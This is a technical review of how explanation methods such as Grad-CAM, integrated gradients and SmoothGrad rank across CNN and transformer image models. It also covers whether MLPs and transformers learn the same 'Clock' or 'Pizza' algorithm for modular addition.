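Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by hit rate on each model, then averaged the correlations between the rankings for all pairs of models. The mean correlation was 0.35, with a 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.48. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17.

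The two CAM methods account for much of the low correlation between models. Without them, the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, recalculated from the published hit rates, rises from 0.17 to 0.87, and the mean over all pairs rises from 0.35 to 0.60. Leaving out the two EfficientViT models instead raises the mean to 0.63. Choosing SmoothGrad because it did well on ResNet-50 would have worked well on every transformer here, but choosing Grad-CAM would have caused trouble with linear attention.

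The transformers also differed from one another. Integrated gradients had a hit rate of at least 0.90 on ResNet-50, MobileViT-v2 and both EfficientViT models, but was close to chance on the other four models. For this method, the linear-attention models were more like the CNN than the standard transformer.

The hit rate is a lenient measure because most objects are large and central. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on Swin-B, even though only about half of its map's total score fell on the object. By the stricter outline measure, VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight models. But this leniency does not explain the low correlation. For the six methods with outline scores, the mean correlation is about 0.4 across all eight models and about 0.8 without the two EfficientViT models.

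### Stability, faithfulness and complexity

The mean correlation between rankings can also be calculated for the other qualities, using results from the Friedman test. Nishankar and colleagues used this test to check whether some methods consistently rank above others. With 11 methods and eight models, the mean correlation is $(\chi^2/10-1)/7$, where $\chi^2$ is the test statistic.

| Quality | Measure | Mean correlation between models |
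|---|---|---|
| Localisation | hit rate | 0.35 |
| Stability | Max-Sensitivity | 0.38 |
| Faithfulness | Faithfulness Correlation | −0.02 |
| Faithfulness | Faithfulness Estimate | 0.18 |
| Complexity | sparseness | 0.74 |

Stability rankings carried over about as well as localisation rankings. RISE and SmoothGrad were fairly stable on every model, probably because both average over many altered copies of the image. Attention rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, with a Max-Sensitivity of 0.09 (lower is more stable), but its maps were nearly flat and its hit rate of 0.64 was close to chance. AttnLRP was less stable, with a Max-Sensitivity of 0.93, but had a higher hit rate of 0.83.

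VarGrad's mean Max-Sensitivity was 0.61 on ResNet-50 and 73.5 on Swin-B. A few images with extreme scores dominate the mean, so it is a poor measure of the typical image. Nishankar and colleagues suspect that added noise has abrupt effects at the edges of Swin's attention windows, but they did not test this.

Faithfulness Correlation seems to have recorded mostly noise, so the disagreement between its rankings doesn't show that faithfulness fails to carry over. For each picture, the benchmark replaced 20 random sets of 224 pixels, each less than half a percent of the picture, and checked whether a set's total score predicted the change in the output. The standard deviations of the resulting correlations across pictures were between 0.22 and 0.25, close to the roughly 0.23 expected from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers.

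Sparseness rankings were the most consistent across models, but sparseness depends heavily on how each method computes its map. RISE always spreads its scores widely, and LIME concentrates them in a few patches. Computing times ranged from 21 milliseconds for SmoothGrad to 11 seconds for occlusion, averaged over the models.

### Why Grad-CAM suits some networks

Grad-CAM weights each feature map $A^k$ by its average gradient and adds the maps up:

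$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad M_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k_{ij}\Bigr)$$

where $Y$ is the score of the predicted class and $Z$ is the number of positions in the grid, usually 49 in a 7×7 grid.

ResNet-50 averages each feature map over all positions and then applies a linear layer:

$$Y=b+\sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}$$

The gradient is $w_k/Z$ at every position, so each entry of the heat map before the ReLU is exactly what that position adds to the class score. The entries sum to $Y-b$, so the map satisfies a form of conservation at the last layer.

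This calculation assigns credit to positions in the last grid, not to parts of the photograph. In a CNN, a position's features come mostly from the surrounding part of the picture. Attention can bring in features from anywhere in the picture, just as it can add information about other words to a word's vector, so a bright spot in the heat map may be far from the object that caused it.

Nishankar and colleagues give this explanation for EfficientViT. They checked that its last grid was as fine as Swin's, which ruled out a missing or coarser feature map. They also measured how much feature strength varied across the grid in 20 pictures. The coefficient of variation was 0.29 for EfficientViT and 0.56 for Swin, so feature strength was more even in EfficientViT.

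But global mixing cannot be the whole explanation, because ViT-B/16 also lets every position attend to every other, and Grad-CAM had a hit rate of 0.93 on that model. The evenness of EfficientViT's features may matter more, or the layers between its last grid and the class score may break the simple relation that holds in ResNet-50. Replacing linear attention with ordinary attention in an otherwise identical network would be a better test.

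### Grad-CAM++ and division by almost zero

Grad-CAM++ gives each position its own weight, using higher derivatives of the class score:

$$\alpha=\frac{D_2}{2D_2+S\,D_3}$$

Here $D_2$ and $D_3$ are the second and third derivatives at that position, and $S$ is the sum of the feature map. If $D_2=1$ and $S D_3=-1.9$, the weight is 10. If $S D_3$ is −1.99 instead, the weight is 100, and at −2.01 it is −100. A tiny change in the picture can therefore change the heat map greatly.

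Nishankar and colleagues argue that global attention makes this more likely because it causes the third-derivative term to combine positive and negative contributions from the whole image. They reran both CAM methods on 100 images. The table gives the median Max-Sensitivity, with the mean in brackets.

| Model | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Blank Grad-CAM++ maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.26 (0.32) | 0.19 (0.21) | 0 |
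| ViT-B/16 | 0.24 (0.27) | 2.03 (18.1) | 12 |
| Swin-B | 0.18 (0.20) | 0.18 (0.20) | 0 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | 0.15 (0.20) | 0.15 (0.18) | 0 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.25 (0.29) | 0.77 (1.53) | 78 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.20 (0.23) | 0.22 (0.25) | 0 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.89 (1.49) | 0.71 (276) | 16 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.86 (1.48) | 0.84 (1.94) | 10 |

On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM++ is much less stable than Grad-CAM by the median as well as the mean, so the difference holds even for a typical picture. A changed prediction probably didn't cause this, since it should have disturbed Grad-CAM too. On EfficientViT-B1, by contrast, the very large mean for Grad-CAM++ comes from a single picture with a value of about 23,000, and the median is slightly better than Grad-CAM's. The means seem to leave out blank maps. If the medians do too, MaxViT-S's median of 0.77 covers only 22 pictures.

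The proposed mechanism fits ViT-B/16 and MaxViT-S but is incomplete. When the class score is linear in the last feature map, as in ResNet-50, $D_2$ and $D_3$ are zero and the formula gives 0/0. Software usually avoids this by replacing them with $g^2$ and $g^3$, where $g$ is the gradient, which turns the weight into $1/(2+Sg)$. Since the method keeps only positive gradients, this denominator can reach zero only if $S$ is negative. The normalised vectors of ViT-B/16 contain negative values, while the last feature map of ResNet-50 has none because it has passed through a ReLU, so negative features may contribute to the instability whether or not attention is global.

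Software choices also affect plain Grad-CAM. Its mean Max-Sensitivity on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 in the main experiment and 0.27 in the rerun, which used different code and may have applied Grad-CAM to a different layer.

### What the eight models cannot separate

The models differ in size as well as architecture, from about 9 million to 88 million parameters. Nishankar and colleagues also used only one publicly available trained copy of each model and one random seed for the explanations.

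Some hit rates may also come from fewer than 1,000 pictures. All 33 published rates for PVT-v2-B2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1 are multiples of 0.02, which would always happen with 50 pictures but is very unlikely with 1,000. With 50 pictures, a rate of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.04. On MobileViT-v2, all nine non-CAM methods scored between 0.88 and 0.92, so their order there could be mostly chance. Such noise lowers the correlation between rankings even if the architectures don't differ.

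### A larger benchmark with a different conclusion

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) found only minor differences in how explanation methods ranked across architectures, except for CAM methods and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Their benchmark, LATEC, covers 17 explanation methods, 20 measures and three kinds of data: images, three-dimensional medical scans, and point clouds (sets of points representing an object's surface). For each kind of data, they used three datasets and three architectures, one of them a transformer.

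Those exceptions matter a great deal for images. Grad-CAM ranked joint first of 14 methods for stability on CNNs, but only joint 12th of 17 on the transformer. Klein and colleagues published separate rankings for the transformer and for the other two architectures, and the correlations between them can be calculated for the methods that ran on both:

| Data and methods | Faithfulness | Stability |
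|---|---|---|
| Images, all 14 shared methods | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Images, without CAM methods and LRP | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Medical scans, all 14 shared methods | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Point clouds, 11 shared methods | 0.60 | 0.49 |

For stability on images, the correlation is no higher than in the newer benchmark. It rises to 0.90 without the CAM methods and LRP, much as the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 rose without the CAM methods. The two benchmarks largely agree that, for images, most methods keep roughly the same order across architectures, except for a few that rely on a particular internal structure.

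Several choices made the differences in LATEC look smaller. Klein and colleagues average the ranks from ten or so faithfulness measures and six stability measures, which reduces noise but can hide a method's failure on one measure. Three of their stability measures are closely related and usually give similar rankings. Expected Gradients, which they treat as the same method as GradientSHAP, ranked first on all three but seventh of 17 on Max-Sensitivity, so the average counts essentially the same result three times. Still, averaging did not remove the disagreement over stability on images, so it explains only part of the contrast.

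The choice of models also matters. LATEC could not detect problems with linear attention because its only image transformer, DeiT, uses ordinary global attention. The closest comparison to LATEC's in Nishankar and colleagues' data is between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, whose hit-rate rankings have a correlation of 0.48. LATEC also did not test localisation, on which the headline figure of 0.35 is based.

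Even measures with the same name may not be comparable. For Max-Sensitivity on images, LATEC ranks integrated gradients first and Grad-CAM 12th, while Nishankar and colleagues, using ResNet-50, rank them seventh and third of 11. LATEC may have measured absolute changes in the maps, and Nishankar and colleagues relative ones. LATEC's ranking favours methods with sparse maps, as absolute changes would. Two 224×224 maps with values between 0 and 1 can't be more than 224 apart in Euclidean distance, so the value of 23,000 that Nishankar and colleagues report suggests they divided by the size of a nearly blank map.

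Klein and colleagues also adapted the explanation methods to the architectures. They trained their CNNs with ReLUs because CAM methods and LRP are designed for features without negative values. For transformers, they kept the original activation functions, used absolute values in the CAM methods and chose a different LRP rule. They acknowledge that the changes to LRP affect its performance. Part of the difference between architectures may therefore come from different versions of a method.

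### Point clouds, MLPs and graphs

The point-cloud results are the most relevant to MLPs and graph networks. PointNet applies the same small MLP to every point and then takes the maximum over the points. DGCNN connects each point to its nearest neighbours and passes messages between them, so it is a graph network. Klein and colleagues call both of these models CNNs. The third model is a transformer.

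Faithfulness rankings agreed less between the three point cloud models than between the image models or between the scan models. The change in LRP's rule could be a reason, since LRP fell from joint fourth of 11 methods on PointNet and DGCNN to last on the transformer. But gradient times input rose from joint fourth to first, although its procedure was the same on all three. CAM methods can't be a reason, because LATEC did not use them on point clouds.

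This is some evidence that differences between MLPs, graph networks and transformers are larger than those between CNNs and image transformers. The evidence is limited because it comes from three datasets, one model of each type and 50 examples per score. The published rankings also combine PointNet and DGCNN, so they don't show how the MLP-based model compares with the graph network.

### Does stability belong to the model?

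Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that researchers should name the explanation method whenever they call a model's explanations stable, just as they should name the test when they report statistical significance. They trained three CNNs to sort chest X-rays into five classes, and all three reached an AUC above 0.99.

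Elangovan and Ting compared explanations from two stages of training rather than adding noise to the X-rays. Only the final classification layer had been trained on X-rays by epoch 8, but all the layers had by epoch 19. Elangovan and Ting kept the 2,430 test images that all three models classified correctly at both stages. For each image, they marked the areas scoring above 0.2 in the heat map from each stage, then divided the area of the overlap by the total area marked in either map.

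Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, a related method that weights each position by its own gradient, gave different stability rankings for the top two models. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3's explanations changed least, with an overlap of 0.777 against 0.699 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201's explanations changed least, at 0.690 against 0.643 for InceptionV3. ResNet50V2 came last with both methods, at 0.519 and 0.383.

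These averages give rare classes more weight, and tuberculosis counts for more than half of the total. The separate classes look different:

| Class | LayerCAM, DenseNet201 | LayerCAM, InceptionV3 | Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 | Grad-CAM++, InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.833 | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.622 |
| Pneumonia | 0.711 | 0.774 | 0.677 | 0.606 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.617 | 0.775 | 0.615 | 0.688 |
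| COVID-19 | 0.825 | 0.720 | 0.818 | 0.404 |
| Lung opacity | 0.695 | 0.767 | 0.691 | 0.725 |

The order of the two models reverses between methods only for pneumonia. For the other four classes, the same model leads under both methods, but by different amounts. InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM is only 0.019 in what appears to be an unweighted comparison, which Elangovan and Ting classify as a negligible effect.

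The drift in explanations may also reflect how much each model still had to learn. At epoch 8, InceptionV3 had an F1 score of 0.767, compared with 0.935 for DenseNet201. A network that improves a lot probably changes how it uses the image, and a faithful explanation should change with it. Keeping only images that the models classified correctly doesn't rule this out, because a model may have been barely right at first and confident later. Low overlap therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model or the method is at fault.

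Elangovan and Ting anticipate and accept the objection that different methods measure different things and need not agree. They say it supports their position, because a result from one method then can't establish stability in general. Their argument is sound, but their experiment supports it only weakly. The Grad-CAM++ medians support it better because they come from adding noise to the input. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ were equally stable on Swin-B, but Grad-CAM++ was about eight times less stable on ViT-B/16, so neither the model nor the method alone accounts for the difference.

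They recommend testing at least two methods that work on different principles, preferring models whose stability varies little between methods, and requiring makers of medical software to name their explanation method in applications to regulators. Low variation alone is not enough, because a model can be equally unstable under every method.

### Comparing only unchanged predictions

If a small change in the input alters the prediction, the explanation should usually change too. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) therefore compares explanations only when the predicted class stays the same. It tests Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and LIME on three CNNs and ViT-B/16, using about 70,000 images from three datasets. Each image was rotated by 15 degrees, shifted by 20 pixels, brightened, given added noise or compressed.

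The stability score averages three measures of how well the two heat maps match: similarity of local patterns, agreement in ranking all the pixels, and overlap between the 100 highest-scoring pixels. On ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM scored 0.722, integrated gradients 0.457, GradientSHAP 0.429 and LIME 0.332. The order was the same on the other two datasets. Integrated gradients was most stable on ViT-B/16, but changing the model made less difference than changing the method.

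This fits the earlier medians, in which Grad-CAM was about equally stable on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. It does not contradict the failures on other models, because the suite includes neither Grad-CAM++ nor linear attention. Whether architecture seems important depends largely on which methods and models are tested.

The scoring also favours coarse maps. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compare heat maps pixel by pixel without first undoing the rotation or shift applied to the image. If a dog moves 20 pixels to the right, a perfect explanation should move with it, but the suite counts that movement as instability. Grad-CAM is penalised less because each cell of its 7×7 grid covers 32 pixels. Its coarse resolution may therefore explain part of its advantage over finer maps.

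On average, only 0.1% of pictures passed the test by keeping their predicted class after a shift, and only 0.8% after brightening, so the suite provides little evidence about either change. The models apparently had no extra training on two of the datasets, and for one of these they used a newly added output layer, so the explanations there may describe predictions with little meaning.

The published figures also conflict. The average share of ImageNet pictures that kept their class is 63.3%, higher than the 41% average of the highest rates listed for the five changes. Grad-CAM's mean on ImageNet is 0.722, lower than the 0.790 given in the text for the model on which it did worst. The order of the methods may well be right, but the exact gaps between methods and between architectures are uncertain.

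Requiring the predicted class to stay the same is still useful, though the requirement could be stricter. The probability of "dog" can fall from 0.95 to 0.40 while "dog" remains the top class, and a faithful explanation might then change a lot. Because each model is filtered separately, the models may also be scored on different pictures. A fairer comparison would keep only pictures on which every model's class stayed the same, just as Elangovan and Ting kept only pictures that every model classified correctly.

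### Architectures these tests leave out

None of these four studies tests an MLP on tabular data, a recurrent network or an attention-pooling model for text. Apart from the point-cloud experiments, they compare CNNs with one another or with image transformers. Results for graph networks come from separate experiments that used other explainers and measures, so they can't show whether the same rankings hold for graph networks.

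The studies also don't measure how much their rankings change when the same architecture is retrained. Two copies of ResNet-50 trained with different seeds might agree no better than ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, whose agreement was 0.48.

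## Modular addition: whether MLPs and transformers learn the same algorithm

Attributions show which inputs mattered to a network, but not how the network combined them. To compare how networks compute, researchers use tasks small enough to check a network on every possible input. The best studied is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. One group concluded that attention changes the algorithm a network learns for this task, while another concluded that it does not. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about how much two computations can differ and still count as the same algorithm.

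### Numbers on a circle

The sum of $a$ and $b$ modulo $n$ is the remainder after dividing $a+b$ by $n$. Most of the experiments use $n=59$, which gives only $59^2=3{,}481$ pairs of inputs. The network computes a score, called a logit, for each of the 59 possible answers and outputs the answer with the highest logit.

The network receives each number as a separate token with its own vector, or embedding, and nothing tells it that 4 comes after 3. During training, the embeddings often form circles:

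$$E_a=(\cos wa,\ \sin wa),\qquad w=\frac{2\pi k}{n}$$

Here $k$ is the frequency, or how many times the numbers wind around the circle. A clock face has $k=1$ and $n=12$, so each hour adds 30°. A trained network usually has several circles with different frequencies, each in its own dimensions. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) found that loops became more pronounced in the embeddings of both an MLP and a transformer when the networks began to answer unseen pairs correctly. Both architectures therefore start with circular embeddings, and the dispute is about what they do next.

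### Clock and Pizza

Nanda and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer and concluded that it adds angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called this algorithm Clock and described a second one, Pizza, that adds vectors.

Clock multiplies the coordinates of the two embeddings, using the identity

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos wa\,\cos wb-\sin wa\,\sin wb$$

and a similar one for the sine. On the 12-hour clock, 1 is at (0.87, 0.5) and 3 is at (0, 1). The identities give (−0.5, 0.87), which is at 120°, the position of 4. An attention layer could perform these multiplications because it multiplies vectors by weights that themselves depend on the tokens.

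Pizza starts with the vector sum:

$$E_a+E_b=2\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

For 1 and 3, the vector sum has length 1.73 and points at 60°, the angle of their midpoint, 2. Doubling the angle gives 120°, which is the answer, 4. The numbers 7 and 9 also add up to 4 modulo 12, and their vector sum points at 8, directly opposite 2. Doubling its angle of 240° gives 480°, which is again 120°. The vector sums of all pairs with the same answer therefore lie on one line through the centre, and the region closest to that line looks like two opposite slices of pizza.

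A ReLU layer can approximate the doubling because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t$ and two ReLUs can compute an absolute value. For the inputs 1 and 3, an example circuit from Zhong and colleagues produces an angle of 117°, which is still closest to the angle for 4.

The two algorithms score a possible answer $c$ differently:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos(w(a+b-c)),\qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

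| Inputs | Right answer | Length of vector sum | Clock score of right answer | Pizza score of right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 1.73 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 1 and 6 | 7 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Because 1 and 7 are opposite each other, their vectors cancel and Pizza gives every answer a score of zero. The same happens for 2 and 8 and for 3 and 9, even though the three pairs have different sums. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores. Using several circles helps because different pairs are nearly opposite at each frequency.

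An attribution would not show which algorithm a network used. When the inputs are 1 and 3, gradient times input on the embeddings gives the two numbers equal credit under either algorithm (1 each under Clock, 0.43 each under Pizza).

### From constant to learned attention

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with ordinary learned attention and others with every attention weight fixed at 1. With constant attention, the layer applies a linear map to each of the two tokens' vectors and adds the results, so the network is essentially an MLP applied to their sum, except that the residual connection also adds the second token's own vector.

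They connected the two designs with a setting called the attention rate, $\alpha$:

$$M'=\alpha M+(1-\alpha)J$$

where $M$ is the matrix of learned attention weights and $J$ is a matrix of ones. At $\alpha=0$ attention is constant, and at $\alpha=1$ it is fully learned.

Two measures separated the algorithms. Gradient symmetricity compares the gradients of a logit with respect to the two embeddings and averages their cosine similarity. Pizza depends only on the vector sum, so the gradients are equal and the measure is 1. For an exact Clock, the similarity for a single circle is $\cos(w(a-b))$, which averages to 0 over all pairs. Distance irrelevance measures whether the score of the right answer depends on the difference between the inputs:

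$$q=\frac{\frac1n\sum_d \mathrm{std}\,(L_{i,i+d}\mid i)}{\mathrm{std}\,(L_{i,j}\mid i,j)}$$

Here $L_{i,j}$ is the logit of the correct answer for inputs $i$ and $j$. If the logit depends only on the difference $d$, as in Pizza, $q$ is 0. Zhong and colleagues treat values of $q$ up to about 0.4 as typical of Pizza and higher values as typical of Clock.

The example network with constant attention had a gradient symmetricity of 0.99 and a distance irrelevance of 0.17, while the one with learned attention had values of 0.33 and 0.85. With only one circle kept in the embeddings, the constant-attention network failed completely at certain differences between $a$ and $b$, as expected of the Pizza algorithm, and its overall accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy rose to 91.4%. The learned-attention network's accuracy did not depend on the difference between the inputs even with one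 circle, and it reached 100% with three.

When Zhong and colleagues varied the attention rate, networks changed fairly sharply from Pizza at low rates to Clock at high rates. Wider networks needed a higher rate to switch, which they suggest is because extra width benefits the linear layers more than attention, whose weights remain single numbers. After several tries, they also found a network with fully learned attention and a width of 1,024 that met their criteria for Pizza. Learned attention therefore made Clock more likely in their experiments but did not guarantee it.

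The two algorithms describe only some of the trained networks. Among networks that answered every validation pair correctly, 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers had embeddings circular enough to analyse. Some of the others had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

The measures also have weaknesses. An exact Clock gives every right answer the same logit, so the numerator and denominator of $q$ are both zero. In practice, $q$ depends on small variations in a Clock's logits. The example network's gradient symmetricity of 0.33 is well above the 0 expected from an exact Clock, so even this network may be a mixture. Zhong and colleagues allow for mixtures in which some circles follow one algorithm and some the other.

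### How the MLP layer doubles the angle

Zhong and colleagues established that the MLP layer doubles the angle, and they did so largely by running the layer on all inputs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* how the layer's neurons together double the angle.

Each neuron responds most strongly when the vector sum points in a particular direction, and then raises the scores of answers near twice that angle. For 1 and 3, the sum points at 60°. A neuron tuned to 60° responds most and supports the answer at 120°, which is 4. Neurons tuned to 30° and 90° respond less and support 2 and 6, but these two contributions are equally strong and balance around 4. If the neurons cover all directions evenly, their total approaches an integral:

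$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

In this formula, $k$ is the angle called $w$ above, and $\phi$ sets the direction a neuron is tuned to. The network adds up the contributions of a finite number of neurons, much as one estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles.

In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, which had 512 neurons in this layer, the sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5%. Without running every input, they also proved upper limits of 48% to 70% on this error. These limits show that the explanation accounts for a real part of the computation, but they are too high to prove that the neurons are as accurate as the measurements suggest. Of 151 networks trained with different seeds, 100 had the same main frequency on the input and output sides of every neuron.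 Among the circles in those 100 networks, 82% had measured errors below 10%.

These constant-attention networks had an unexpected feature. The Clock formula fitted the main network's logits better than the Pizza formula, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86 (1 is a perfect fit). Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker second frequency in most neurons, double the main one. It adds a term proportional to

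$$-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

to the logits. This term helps exactly where Pizza is weak. If it has 0.4 times the weight of the Pizza term, the score of the right answer becomes 0.6 for 1 and 1, 0.67 for 1 and 3, and 0.4 for 1 and 7. Without it, the scores are 1, 0.87 and 0. A network that adds vectors can therefore have logits that depend only weakly on the difference between its inputs, so Clock-like logits do not prove that a network adds angles.

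### One algorithm at a higher level

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same procedure, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under this theorem, a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, suppose an answer on a 12-hour clock leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 0 when divided by 4. The first remainder leaves 2, 5, 8 and 11 as possibilities, and the second leaves 0, 4 and 8, so the answer must be 8.

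Circles can represent such sets. With a modulus of 12 and a frequency of 4, the numbers 2, 5, 8 and 11 all land on the same point. The modulus 59 is prime, so no frequency puts different numbers on the same point, but a frequency of 20 puts numbers that differ by 3 only 6° apart. A neuron that responds strongly to 8 therefore also responds to 5 and 11. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only the right answer scores highly at every frequency.

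A few frequencies are enough. McCracken and colleagues prove that if $m$ frequencies are chosen at random and

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1},$$

then with probability at least $\rho$ the right answer beats every other answer by more than $\delta m$. For $n=59$, $\rho=0.9$ and $\delta=0.1$, five frequencies suffice. The right answer then scores 5, and no other answer scores more than 4.5. The required number grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and the number of frequencies in trained networks grew in the same way for MLPs and for transformers with constant or learned attention. The proof assumes scores of the Clock form, however, so it does not directly cover a network whose scores shrink for nearly opposite inputs.

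McCracken and colleagues also found that MLPs with learned embeddings or a second hidden layer use only a few frequencies, as transformers do, though the researchers don't know why. In earlier studies, one-layer MLPs had used every available frequency, 29 for a modulus of 59, while transformers used only a few. But those MLPs received each number as a vector with a single 1 in it, whereas the transformers learned their embeddings.

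Their evidence for a shared algorithm comes largely from replacing neurons with simple waves. In the first layer of every architecture, the input to most neurons was close to

$$N(a,b)=\cos(wa+\phi_L)+\cos(wb+\phi_R)$$

where the phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ determine which values of $a$ and $b$ excite the neuron most. Under a wide range of training settings, replacing neurons with fitted waves did not reduce accuracy. Deeper layers did differ. In MLPs, sums of separate waves in $a$ and $b$ were sufficient in every layer, while transformers also needed waves in $a+b$, which contain products of the two inputs.

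McCracken and colleagues claim that these networks share a general procedure, though they may carry it out in different steps. They compare it to a search algorithm that one programmer writes with a linked list and another with a queue. Their result is compatible with a real difference between Clock and Pizza, because the procedure requires only that a network combine several frequencies, and networks could compute each frequency in different ways.

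### Three discs and a torus

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues make the stronger claim that constant and learned attention produce the same algorithm, even at the level where Clock and Pizza should differ. They compared both types of attention with two MLPs, one that receives the sum of the embeddings and one that receives them concatenated.

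For each network, they grouped first-layer neurons by frequency and looked at the inputs to a whole group, before the ReLU, for all 3,481 pairs. If the neurons have the simple form above and each one has equal phases, they respond only to the vector sum. Two coordinates then describe the whole group:

$$(\cos wa+\cos wb,\ \sin wa+\sin wb)$$

These points fill a disc. If the two phases are unrelated, describing the group takes four coordinates, $(\cos wa,\sin wa,\cos wb,\sin wb)$, which form a torus, the shape of a doughnut's surface. The pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all fall on the centre of the disc but are separate points on the torus.

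In example networks with learned attention, constant attention or summed embeddings, two components explained more than 99% of the variance, which indicates a disc. With concatenated embeddings, four components explained about 25% each, which indicates a torus. The two transformers were Zhong and colleagues' published models, so the network they had classified as a Clock also contained the disc expected from Pizza. Its neurons also responded most when $a$ and $b$ were close, as in Pizza.

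Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained 703 networks of each type and recorded which input pair activated each neuron most. They compared the distributions of these pairs across network types using maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 for identical distributions, and did the same for Zhong and colleagues' two measures.

| Comparison | Most exciting inputs | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
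|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Summed MLP and constant attention | 0.10 | 1.27 | 0.75 |
| Summed MLP and learned attention | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Concatenated MLP and constant attention | 0.20 | 1.35 | 1.23 |
| Concatenated MLP and learned attention | 0.17 | 1.24 | 1.10 |
| Summed and concatenated MLP | 0.29 | 1.35 | 1.25 |

The two kinds of attention were closest on all three measures, but all the differences were statistically significant. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues label the 0.78 a very strong difference in their table but call the distance small in their text. Gradient symmetricity also separates the summed MLP from constant attention almost as clearly as it separates the two MLPs. The residual connection may contribute because it gives the second number a separate route to the neurons. Maximum mean discrepancy also depends on how cleanly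 two groups separate, so a small but consistent difference can give a large value.

Training settings differed too. The penalty on large weights was 100 times stronger for the MLPs than for constant attention, with learned attention in between. Some differences in the table may therefore come from training rather than architecture.

### Whether the disc rules out Clock

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that the first layer must form a disc or a torus, and that the Clock representation cannot occur. The proof assumes simple neurons, phases that follow the same distribution for both inputs, and phases that vary continuously between neurons. The first assumption alone excludes Clock in this layer, because a simple neuron receives one wave in $a$ plus one wave in $b$, while Clock needs products of the two. Experiments therefore have to show that trained neurons are simple before the proof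 can rule out Clock in trained networks.

Most neurons combine only separate waves in $a$ and $b$, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found some in networks with learned attention that also include a wave in $a+b$. They conclude that these networks use attention as a weak nonlinearity, which provides a small amount of the multiplication that Clock requires. They acknowledge this in an appendix.

The proof also shows that any difference between a neuron's phases makes the shape four-dimensional in theory, but a small difference leaves it almost flat. If the phases differ by $\Delta$, the disc's two dimensions contain $\cos^2(\Delta/2)$ of the neuron's variance. That is 100% when the phases are equal, 99% when they differ by about 11°, and 75% when they differ by 60°.

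A small remainder could still matter for nearly opposite inputs. Their vector sum lies close to the centre of the disc and carries little information, so even 1% of the variance could determine the answer. This might explain why Zhong and colleagues' learned-attention network handled nearly opposite inputs well with only one circle left, when a pure disc should have failed. Yip and colleagues' second frequency doesn't easily explain this result, because removing the other circles from the embeddings should have removed that frequency too. One could test whether the remainder matters by deleting everything outside the disc's two dimensions in a one-circle network and checking its accuracy on nearly opposite pairs.

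Zhong and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply. A shorter paper, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, says the case is fully resolved and that the networks share one algorithmic and geometric solution. Others still use the older distinction. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, describes Clock and Pizza as different algorithms for the same task and cites McCracken and colleagues' unified account.

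### Joining the inputs

The clearest difference in these experiments is between adding the embeddings and concatenating them. The MLP that adds them forms a disc, while the MLP that concatenates them forms a torus. A transformer with learned attention resembles the MLP that adds. Zhong and colleagues had already seen signs of this difference in small networks without attention, where concatenation led to what they called "radically different" behaviour, with fewer circular embeddings and much higher distance irrelevance.

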